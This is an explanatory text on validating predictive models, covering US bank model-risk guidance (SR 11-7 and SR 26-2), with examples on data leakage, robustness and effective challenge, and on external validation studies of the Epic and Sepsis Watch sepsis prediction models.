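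Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. Its main form is back-testing, which uses data from a period that played no part in development. Suppose the model gave 2,000 later borrowers an average default risk of 10%, so the bank expected 200 defaults, but 245 borrowers defaulted. If borrowers default independently, chance alone would usually keep the number between about 174 and 226. The true range is wider, because an event such as a factory closure can make many borrowers default together. Under SR 11-7, the bank should find out whether the model leaves out something important, whether it handles an input wrongly, or whether the extra defaults were due to chance.

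Back-testing a two-year forecast takes two years, so under SR 11-7 banks were also expected to track early-warning measures, such as the share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months. These measures were meant to supplement back-testing, not replace it.

Finally, the validator writes down the model's limits and recommends a decision. The approver might limit the loan model to salaried applicants, as in the earlier example, and also set a minimum credit score of 600 and require a new review after six months. Under SR 11-7, a bank that found significant deficiencies was to forbid the model's use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until they were fixed. If they could not be fixed within the model's design, the bank was to reject the model.

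Banks sometimes prefer to keep a flawed model and add a safety margin, a practice SR 11-7 warns about. Suppose the model estimates an 8% risk for a group of self-employed applicants whose true risk is 25%. Adding three points to every estimate raises theirs to 11%, still far below the rejection threshold, but it also pushes some salaried applicants above the threshold, and the bank turns them away.

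A bank may also start using a model before validation is complete. SR 26-2 gives an urgent business need as a possible reason, and suggests informing the relevant people of the model's limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

### Held-out loans and leaked answers

Most of the figures in a developer's report come from loans that were not used to fit the model. Developers can choose these loans in several ways, and the choice affects how reliable the result is.

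The simplest method is to hold back a random fifth of the loans for testing, as in the internal validation described earlier. In cross-validation, the developer divides the loans into five parts, fits the model five times, each time leaving out a different part for testing, and averages the five results. This uses every loan once for testing, which helps when defaults are scarce.

Both methods mix loans from different years, so the model has learned from borrowers who faced the same economy as the test borrowers. In an out-of-time test, the developer fits the model on older loans and tests it on newer ones. This is closer to how the bank will use the model, since it will always apply it to loans made after the ones it learned from. The result is often worse, but it is usually a more accurate estimate of how the model will perform in use. SR 26-2 mentions both out-of-sample and out-of-time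 tests, and SR 11-7 states that performance on held-out samples is no substitute for back-testing.

Data leakage makes all of these tests unreliable. It occurs when the model has access during development to information that it will not have when the bank uses it, or that reveals the outcomes of the test cases. The model then performs better in the tests than it will after launch.

An obvious case is an input recorded after the outcome. If the loan file has a field for "number of calls from the collections department", a model that uses it will predict default very well on past loans but will be useless for new applicants, because nobody has called them yet. A less obvious case is a field such as "current employer", which a clerk may have updated after the application, when the borrower lost the job and stopped paying.

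Leakage can also come from how the data is split into training and test sets. If a customer has taken out three loans, a random split may put two in the training data and one in the test data, and the model can then do well on the third by recognising the customer. Ignoring dates can cause leakage too. To simulate a model launched in January 2024, a developer can use only loans whose two-year outcome was known by then, which are those from January 2022 or earlier. Including loans from mid-2023 would add information about the economy in 2024 and 2025 to the training data.

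The most deceptive kind of data leakage occurs when the developer prepares the data before splitting it. Suppose a dataset has 20 borrowers, 10 of whom defaulted, and 1,000 columns of random coin flips. Each column has about a 2% chance of matching the outcome for at least 15 of the 20 borrowers, so about 21 columns will do so by luck. The developer keeps those 21 and then sets aside five borrowers at random for testing. On average, each remaining column will match at least 75% of the test borrowers' outcomes, because the developer chose it partly for matching them. For new borrowers, it will be right half the time. If the developer had set the five aside first and chosen columns using only the other 15, the test would have correctly measured accuracy at about 50%.

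The same thing happens in a milder form when a developer fills in missing incomes with an average taken over all the loans, including the test loans. The effect may be tiny in a large dataset, but the validator can't know that without repeating the step with an average taken over the training loans alone.

To find leakage, a validator can check when the bank learned the value of each input. Removing a suspiciously strong input and refitting the model shows how much of the performance depended on it. The validator can also split the data by customer and redo every preparation step using only the training data. The best protection is to have the model make estimates for real applicants and store them until the outcomes are known, because an estimate recorded before the outcome existed cannot contain it.

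### When the average hides a weak segment

A clean test on unseen loans still produces an average, and averages can hide a group for whom the model works badly. Suppose the developer has two versions of the loan model and tests both on the same 10,000 loans. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other loan examples.)

| | Borrowers | Version A correct | Version B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
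| **Salaried** | 9,500 | 8,550 (90%) | 8,645 (91%) |
| **Self-employed** | 500 | 450 (90%) | 355 (71%) |
| **All** | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 9,000 (90%) |

Both versions have the same overall accuracy. Version B makes 95 more correct decisions among salaried borrowers and 95 fewer among the self-employed, but the loss is nineteen times as large as the gain when each is measured as a share of its group.

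Suppose 100 of the 500 self-employed borrowers defaulted, and Version B flagged 25 of them along with 70 who repaid. Its sensitivity in this group is 25%. Its accuracy is 71%, lower than the 80% the bank would have achieved by flagging none of them.

Here the validator knew which group to look at, but often the validator has to search for one. Sudjianto and Zhang describe a procedure that begins by measuring performance separately for each loan type, region and credit score range. The validator can also use a clustering algorithm to group similar borrowers without deciding in advance what makes them similar. This may reveal a group such as people with short credit histories and low scores. The validator then looks for the inputs, and the values of those inputs, that are associated with the errors. For example, a model might be accurate for credit scores from 600 to 750 but inaccurate below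 500 and above 800.

The validator then compares the model's errors on the weak group's training loans with its errors on that group's test loans. If both are high, the model is probably too simple for these borrowers and may need another input or a combination of inputs. If the training errors are low and the test errors are high, the model has memorised a few cases, and the developer should simplify it or find more data. Sometimes a separate model for the group works better.

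When a validator tests many groups, some will look bad by chance. If a model is equally good for every group and each statistical test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing forty groups should produce about two false alarms. Results for small groups are especially noisy. If the model's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy on a group of 50 borrowers could easily fall anywhere from 82% to 98%. A validator who finds a weak segment should therefore check it on fresh loans before asking the developer to rebuild anything. A bank still shouldn't ignore small groups, because if it has too little data on self-employed borrowers, for example, it doesn't know whether the model works for them.

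Measures of uncertainty need similar caution. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend conformal prediction, which puts a range around each estimate. Suppose another model predicts how much the bank will lose on a defaulted loan. The validator takes 999 loans that the developer did not use for fitting and sorts the sizes of the model's errors on them from smallest to largest. If the 900th is $1,800, a prediction of $5,000 becomes a range from $3,200 to $6,800. Ranges made this way contain the true loss at least 90% of the time if the new loans resemble the 999. But this is also an average, so the ranges could contain the true loss for 92% of salaried borrowers and only 60% of the self-employed.

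### Changing the inputs to see what breaks

Robustness is the degree to which performance holds when inputs or conditions change. To test it, the validator deliberately changes an input or condition, runs the model again and compares the results. It helps to agree beforehand on how large a change in performance is acceptable, because a team that wants to launch can find almost any result tolerable.

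**Noisy inputs.** Applicants round their incomes and clerks mistype them. The validator finds out how large these errors are, perhaps by comparing stated incomes with payslips, and adds random errors of that size to the test records. The validator then runs the model many times, counts how many applicants cross the threshold, and measures how far performance falls.

Models built from decision trees can be sensitive to small errors in their inputs. Suppose the model divides applicants at an income of $40,000, so that someone with $40,200 gets an estimated risk of 17% and someone otherwise identical with $39,800 gets 23%. If the bank's threshold is 20%, a rounding error in income can decide whether an applicant gets the loan. If small errors lower a complex model's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.76 but a simple regression's only from 0.80 to 0.79, the bank has good reason to prefer the regression, even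 though the complex model scored higher on the ordinary test.

SR 11-7 also covers changing several inputs at once, which can reveal interactions that changing one at a time would miss. Sudjianto and Zhang add a test in which the validator changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the format of a form, and checks that the estimate stays the same.

To check how missing inputs affect the model, the validator deletes the income from some of the test records and runs the model as the live system would. If the system fills the gap with the average income, a poor applicant who leaves the field blank will look better off than one who answers honestly. People with low or irregular incomes may be most likely to leave it blank, so a more realistic test deletes incomes mainly from their records. Deleting incomes at random would understate the problem.

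**A different mix of applicants.** To estimate how accuracy would change if more self-employed people applied, the bank can give their test records more weight. In the example above, they make up 5% of borrowers. If this rose to 20%, Version A would still be right 90% of the time, but Version B's accuracy would fall to 0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 71% = 87%. This calculation assumes that the model's accuracy within each group stays the same. If self-employed people start to repay differently, or the bank opens in a new region, the bank needs data from the new conditions to measure accuracy.

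**Stress scenarios.** The validator feeds the model values from a severe recession or a sharp rise in interest rates. SR 11-7 recommends extreme values because they help find the limits beyond which a model becomes unreliable. Tree-based models have a particular weakness here. If a model's highest split on debt payments is at 45% of income, it treats applicants who pay 46% and 80% alike when their other inputs are the same. This may have been harmless in the old data, where almost nobody paid 80%, but it could matter a great deal after a jump in interest rates.

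Such a test is hard to score because the bank may have no outcomes for conditions that have never occurred. The validator can still check whether the estimates move in a plausible direction and by a plausible amount. If the bank has loans from an earlier crisis, comparing the estimates with actual defaults on those loans is a stronger check.

Loan applicants may deliberately change a model's inputs to lower their risk scores, whereas random errors raise some scores and lower others. The validator should ask who gains from a lower score, which inputs those people can change, and how easily. For each refused applicant in the test data, the validator can then search for the smallest change that would get them approved.

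The smallest change that gets a loan approved may be one that really reduces risk, such as paying off a credit card. But if it is typing "home improvement" instead of "other" as the reason for the loan, applicants and brokers will soon learn to type it. The bank can drop the input, verify it, or accept that it will lose its predictive value. Loan officers who earn a commission on each loan may also gain, and if they can re-enter an application until the model approves it, they can find such changes themselves. A validator who only studies the data will miss this, so it helps to watch how officers use the system.

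### Who is able to say no

Finding faults is of little use if the bank ignores them, so regulators want effective challenge. Under SR 11-7, effective challenge required expertise ("competence"), independence ("incentives") and standing ("influence").

Expertise includes knowing the business as well as statistics. A good statistician who doesn't know that the bank eased its lending rules in 2022 may mistake the resulting defaults for bad luck.

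Independence depends mainly on what the validator stands to gain. *Auditing Model Risk Management*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, recommends that validators have no part in developing the model and that their raises, bonuses and promotions not depend on it. Developers may still do some of the testing, and are often the best people to do it, but SR 11-7 called for an independent person to review their work critically and carry out additional checks.

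The people who use a model are a poor substitute for a validator because they tend to challenge results that hurt them and accept results that help them. Loan officers, for example, will hear about good customers the model refuses and will complain, but they have less reason to complain when it approves bad ones.

A validator's standing is the hardest requirement to check from an organisation chart. The Federal Reserve suggested in 2011 that a bank could demonstrate it with a record of cases in which validation had led to changes in models or their use. This is a good test. If a team has approved sixty models in a row without conditions, it's more likely that the team can't or won't object than that the developers are exceptionally skilled.

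Internal audit checks whether this arrangement works. The IIA recommends dividing the work into three "lines of defence". The first line is the people who develop, own and use models, the second is the risk managers who validate the models, and the third is the internal auditors, who report to the board.

For the loan model, an auditor would check that the validation report predates the launch and that the bank's list of models includes this one, but would not recalculate the AUROC. SR 11-7 also had auditors assess whether validators had the right incentives to report problems. An auditor might find that the head of validation receives a bonus for launching models on time, a fault that tests on loan data would not reveal.

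If a small bank has no independent validators, developers may have to test their own model. The IIA suggests that internal audit could then review the results. But under SR 11-7, audit staff who did validation work were not to assess the overall framework, since they would be judging their own work. A bank with two internal auditors may therefore have to hire someone from outside.

### Models that the bank did not build

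A bank that buys its loan model still needs to validate it under both SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, even if the vendor refuses to reveal the code, the training data or the method.

Under the 2011 text, a bank should require the vendor to explain the product's design and intended use, supply test results, and state where the product is likely to fail. The bank should also find out how well the vendor's data represent its own customers, because good results on a million borrowers nationwide may mean little for a bank that lends mostly to farmers. It should then keep checking the model against the bank's own outcomes.

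When the code is secret, validators have to rely more on testing the model's behaviour. They can send it pairs of applications that differ in one input and record how the estimate changes. They can also run another model on the same applications and examine the applicants on whom the two disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy if both vendors trained their models on data from the same credit bureau, because the models may make the same mistakes.

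Banks also adjust purchased models, for instance by changing the weights or adding a local input. A vendor's test results do not cover such changes, so the bank has to justify and test them itself. SR 11-7 also called for a contingency plan in case the vendor went out of business or ended the contract. SR 26-2 keeps the advice on customised models but omits the contingency plan.

### What changed in April 2026

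SR 26-2 retains the three components of validation from SR 11-7. It differs in whom it addresses, how detailed it is, and what happens to a bank that disregards it.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Banks concerned** | All banks under the Federal Reserve or the OCC, in proportion to size and model use | Mostly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| **What counts as a model** | A quantitative method that turns data into estimates by applying theories or assumptions | The same idea, but only if the method is complex; simple arithmetic and fixed rules do not count |
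| **Generative and agentic AI** | No mention | Excluded |
| **Timing of reviews** | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model |
| **Independence** | Separation from development, with support from pay, reporting lines and culture | Enough to stay objective; rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| **If a bank does not comply** | Refers to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance itself |

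SR 11-7 had no size limit when it came out in 2011. In *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco told banks in its district that it applied "as appropriate" to every organisation the Federal Reserve supervised. The $1 billion limit often cited in accounts of the change came from another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which adopted SR 11-7 only in 2017. The FDIC did not expect the guidance to apply to most banks below that size, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Adopts Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017). The law firm Orrick attributes the figure to the prior guidance in general in its comparison of the old and new texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

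A bank below the $30 billion limit may still find SR 26-2 relevant if it relies heavily on complex models. The agencies can also still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. KPMG expects examiners to criticize a bank when they find both a departure from the guidance and other evidence of such a practice.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that produce text or other content, or that carry out tasks on their own), but it still covers the loan model. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for the excluded systems, which uses the term "super intelligence" for what the OCC had previously called artificial intelligence. A footnote in the framework leaves other models under the April guidance (OCC, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*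 (2026) that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

Supporters of the change argue that the old guidance had come to be treated as a checklist. Orrick reports complaints that it was applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, and its *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats this. The confusion is understandable, because SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, although this review could simply confirm earlier work.

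A fixed schedule can waste effort. If a bank has six validators and two hundred models, re-approving the call-centre forecast takes time they could spend on the loan model. Flexibility also makes it easier to bring in outside specialists. An adviser in ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook* argues that using outside validators can be defensible if they have the expertise and authority to challenge developers.

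The argument against this flexibility is that people under pressure to launch a model will validate it less thoroughly. SR 11-7 told banks to examine how often staff overrode a model, verify its computer code, and test a revised model alongside the old one before replacing it. SR 26-2 leaves these instructions out. A good validator will still do all three, but can no longer cite explicit regulatory instructions to an impatient head of lending.

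SR 26-2's narrower definition of a model also excludes a rule that refuses anyone whose debts exceed 45% of income, although that rule may turn away more people than the loan model does. The OCC's November framework instead gives more weight to possible consequences than to technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent with permission to initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

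Some critics are more concerned with what the guidance omits. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that banks must work out the risks of AI, and of agentic AI in particular, for themselves. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has attacked the wider loosening of bank supervision and asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

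The dispute about independence seems smaller than either side suggests. The 2011 text already described independence as "not an end in itself" and told banks to judge it by actions and outcomes, so a bank whose validators were independent on paper but reluctant to challenge models fell short then too. The promise not to criticise non-compliance is a bigger change, because it weakens the validator's position inside the bank. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had nevertheless begun to ask about AI during routine examinations.

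It will take time to find out who is right, because a bank that approved a two-year default model under SR 26-2 in the summer of 2026 will not know all the outcomes, even for the model's earliest loans, until the summer of 2028.

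## Does a model that passed its developer's tests work in other hospitals?

A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient developed sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs, whereas a bank has to wait two years to find out whether its model predicted loan defaults correctly. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the same sepsis model, so researchers have been able to compare its developer's figures with results from many other hospitals.

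Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a regression that gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set, the software alerts a doctor or nurse. Epic built the model with data from about 405,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

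### The 2021 test at Michigan

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The trade magazine Healthcare Innovation reported that staff who reassessed patients at every alert would have to evaluate 109 people to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

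Epic disputed the findings, saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning a hospital does before launch (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have given ward staff fewer false alarms.

That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed at least as many sepsis cases, and probably more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The hospital's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

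Epic and the researchers also both cited 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged after doctors had failed to give them antibiotics in time. Epic described them as people doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers pointed out that they were only 7% of the sepsis cases. To find each of them, staff would have had to evaluate about 38 flagged patients, a workload some hospitals might accept for a disease this dangerous.

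The gap in AUROC has more to do with how Epic and the University of Michigan defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill differently, and clinicians miss some cases. Michigan combined the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with a second definition that required measured signs of inflammation and organ damage. Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use.

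*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) showed how much timing matters too. The team measured the model three times on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, changing only which scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All scores until discharge** | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| **Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria** | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
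| **Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment** | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row counts high scores as correct even when the patient already had sepsis. The last row uses only scores from before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of cases, that order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. On these earlier scores alone, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

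One likely reason is that version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. An ordinary held-out test would not reveal this form of data leakage, since the antibiotic orders are in the test records too. Part of the drop also comes from having less information about a patient early in a stay. A simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also got worse, though its AUROC fell less, from 0.60 to 0.51.

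### Version 1 at other hospitals

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled eleven results for version 1, two from Michigan and nine from hospitals in a single network. The average AUROC was 0.65, well below Epic's range.

The model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine hospitals. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Prevalence alone does not change AUROC, so the kind of patient is more likely the cause. In a hospital full of seriously ill people, many patients without sepsis also have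 a fast pulse and abnormal blood tests.

Patel and colleagues reviewed Epic's other predictive models as well, using 22 studies in all.

| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC elsewhere | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis, version 1** | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| **Deterioration (intensive care or death)** | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| **Unplanned readmission** | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
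| **End of life** | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| **Missed appointments** | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The deterioration model nearly matched Epic's figure on average, but its results varied widely. Some of the extreme results come from unusual groups of patients. The 0.63 is for patients with Covid-19, and the 0.51 for readmission is for people receiving antibiotics outside hospital. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, which would make the pooled figures too high. The figures could also be too low, because the failure of a widely used product is more interesting to publish than its success.

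### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It is built from decision trees and trained using a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, although more than 100 organisations still had version 1.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had first retrained it on local data. To make the comparison between sites fair, it used the threshold at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

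| | Michigan | Oregon (OHSU) | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| **Threshold for 60% sensitivity** | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| **Specificity** | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| **PPV** | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| **Encounters with sepsis** | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| **Sepsis cases left out** | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

These AUROCs are in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported for version 2. Version 1 was still running in the background on the same patients, and version 2 did better at every site and threshold. Wong and Singh had both worked on the 2021 study that criticized Epic's model, so the result is hard to dismiss as the work of reviewers friendly to Epic.

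Version 1 had an AUROC of between 0.65 and 0.84 in the new study, depending on the site. At its best site, the model that had done so badly in 2021 did slightly better than Epic had originally promised. The new study defined sepsis differently, and its patients were different too because it included everyone seen in the emergency department.

The mix of patients in a test can greatly affect a model's AUROC. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 among people admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Emergency visits that ended with the patient going home made up 68% of the encounters, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Including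 many patients who are clearly at low risk raises the AUROC because the model can easily rank them below patients with sepsis.

This probably accounts for some of the gap between Michigan and MetroHealth. The median encounter lasted almost a full day at Michigan and about five hours at MetroHealth, which suggests that most people at MetroHealth came to the emergency department and went home. Wong and colleagues also think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient arrives than sepsis that begins in hospital.

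MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

The most practical lesson from the table is that one hospital's threshold may not suit another. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, even though both had retrained the model. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's.

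### The cases that the study left out

The last row of the table needs explanation. Epic found that version 2's scores were erratic during a patient's first hour if the results of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, were not yet available. It advises hospitals to ignore these scores. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, so they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count, because these patients had no usable score.

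At Michigan this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases. The sensitivity of 60% applies to the other 69.9%, so the model gave advance warning in about 42% of all sepsis cases (0.6 × 69.9%). The same calculation gives 51% in Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth.

Leaving these patients out is reasonable when measuring how well the model predicts, because nobody can warn of sepsis before the patient has been examined. Many of them may have been so ill on arrival that no alert was necessary. But a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients the model will help should use the lower figure. The size of the gap also depends on how quickly each hospital's laboratory works, which is unrelated to the model.

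### Counting patients or counting alerts

Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for three days has nearly 300 scores. Most researchers do a patient-level analysis, in which they take each patient's highest score and check whether it reached the threshold. In a prediction-level analysis, they judge each score separately by whether sepsis followed within a set time.

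Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both with the same data: 31,951 stays at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. The hospitals had not retrained the model, and it ran silently, which means that staff did not see its scores. At a threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%. From these figures it is possible to rebuild the patient-level table:

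| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reached 25** | 650 | about 3,830 | about 4,480 |
| **Did not reach 25 beforehand** | 399 | about 27,070 | about 27,470 |
| **Total** | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

The PPV is 650 / 4,480, or 14.5%, which means about six false alarms for each true one. The AUROC was 0.86.

For the prediction-level analysis, Tuttle and colleagues checked each stay hourly, starting two hours after admission. At each hour, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and looked at whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

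Suppose a patient develops sepsis on the third day, and the model raises alerts two hours after admission, that night, the next afternoon, and five hours before the sepsis begins. A patient-level analysis counts one success, while a prediction-level analysis counts one true alert and three false ones, which is closer to what the nurse experienced. If a patient without sepsis sets off ten alerts, the first analysis counts one false positive and the second counts ten.

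Taking the highest score also treats patients with and without sepsis differently. For those with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, a window that can contain 32 scores. For everyone else, they used the highest score from the whole stay. This can make the model look worse when a patient stays three weeks, because a longer stay allows more chances for a false alarm. But half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, after about 19 scores, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. Choosing the eight-hour window also requires knowing when sepsis began, which clinicians don't know when they use the model.

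Other researchers have found a smaller gap. In the four health systems, the AUROC for sepsis within 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85, and Dutta and colleagues measured 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. Their hospitals had retrained the model, which may have helped. The method of calculation may also explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so their result does not reflect the higher risk of sepsis in patients who have just arrived than in those who have been in bed for a week. The PPV was low everywhere, however. In the four health systems, it was 3% to 5% for sepsis within 12 hours.

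Hospitals often try to reduce alerts by muting the model for some hours after each one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later, correct alert. Wong and colleagues found that muting greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

The right analysis depends on how the hospital uses the score. If it puts patients on a watch list once and keeps them there, the patient-level result is a reasonable measure of performance. But most sepsis alerts interrupt staff who must then make an immediate decision, and for this use the patient-level AUROC of 0.86 overstates how well the model performs. The prediction-level result is also imperfect because it depends on an arbitrary time limit. If the limit is eight hours, an alert nine hours before sepsis counts as false.

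### Which patients have sepsis?

No blood test settles whether someone has sepsis, and researchers use several definitions that a computer can apply to medical records. Dutta and colleagues kept the model and the patients the same and changed only the definition.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main use** | Research | Medicare's quality reporting | CDC surveillance |
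| **Basis** | Suspected infection with organ damage | Signs of inflammation with organ damage | Sustained antibiotic treatment with organ damage |
| **Cases** | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| **AUROC** | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| **AUPRC** | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The number of patients counted as having sepsis more than doubles from one definition to another, and the definition on which the model did best depends on the measure. Dutta and colleagues conclude that it did best on Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on. This is true by AUPRC, but by AUROC it did best on SEP-1. Sepsis-3 counts the most cases, and AUPRC rises with prevalence, so some of its lead in AUPRC must come from the higher case count.

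A hospital should use the definition of sepsis that fits its reason for using the model. For example, a hospital that wants to improve its Medicare reports needs to know how well the model performs on SEP-1, which an excellent result on Sepsis-3 doesn't show.

Another weakness of Sepsis-3 as a standard is that it partly depends on what doctors did. A patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics. If the model correctly flags a patient whom every doctor overlooks, the flag counts as a false positive. Once alerts are live, an alert may also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found that the rate of sepsis did not change after version 2 arrived, which suggests that any effect was small, though version 1 had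 already been sending alerts for years.

Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than version 1. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. The evidence from Boston is less clear. Dutta and colleagues saw no fall in AUROC for Sepsis-3 when they counted scores only up to the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate test.

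### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Sepsis Watch, a neural network that Duke University's hospital in North Carolina has used since November 2018, kept its performance elsewhere without local retraining. Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020) developed it on 42,979 admissions and measured an AUROC of 0.88 on held-out records (*Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*). Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) then tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio and measured AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.96 (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*).

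The Ohio test differed from the Duke one in ways that probably raised the AUROC. The development data included only admitted patients, 19% of whom had sepsis. The Ohio data included everyone who came to the emergency department, and about 3% had sepsis. The AUROC had also risen, to 0.94, when the Duke team earlier tried the model on all visits to its own emergency department. The Ohio test also covered only the first 36 hours of each visit. Both teams left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival.

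Valan and colleagues used the same definition of sepsis as the developers, so they didn't test the model under the kind of mismatch in definitions that hurt the performance of Epic's version 1 at Michigan. Most of the team works at Duke, and others work for the company Cohere Med. The study is therefore an external validation, but not an independent one. This doesn't make the result wrong, though an independent team might have tried a second definition.

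The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, also reports a PPV of 16% to 24% at 60% sensitivity, close to the 13% to 26% that Wong and colleagues found for Epic's version 2. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because Sepsis Watch's predictions had to come true within 12 hours and each alert muted the next eight hours of scores.

Even here, a hospital could not have chosen a site's threshold from its AUROC. A small standalone department had the highest AUROC, 0.96. But when Valan and colleagues set each site's threshold to give a PPV of 20%, the model caught only 27% of the sepsis cases there, compared with 76% at the largest department.

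### What the next hospital has to find out

An external validation shows how well a model performed on particular patients, under one definition of the outcome and one way of counting. One bad result is enough to disprove the claim that the model works everywhere. If the model performs well at another hospital, it is more likely to work at the next one, especially if the two treat similar patients, but the next hospital still needs a local test.

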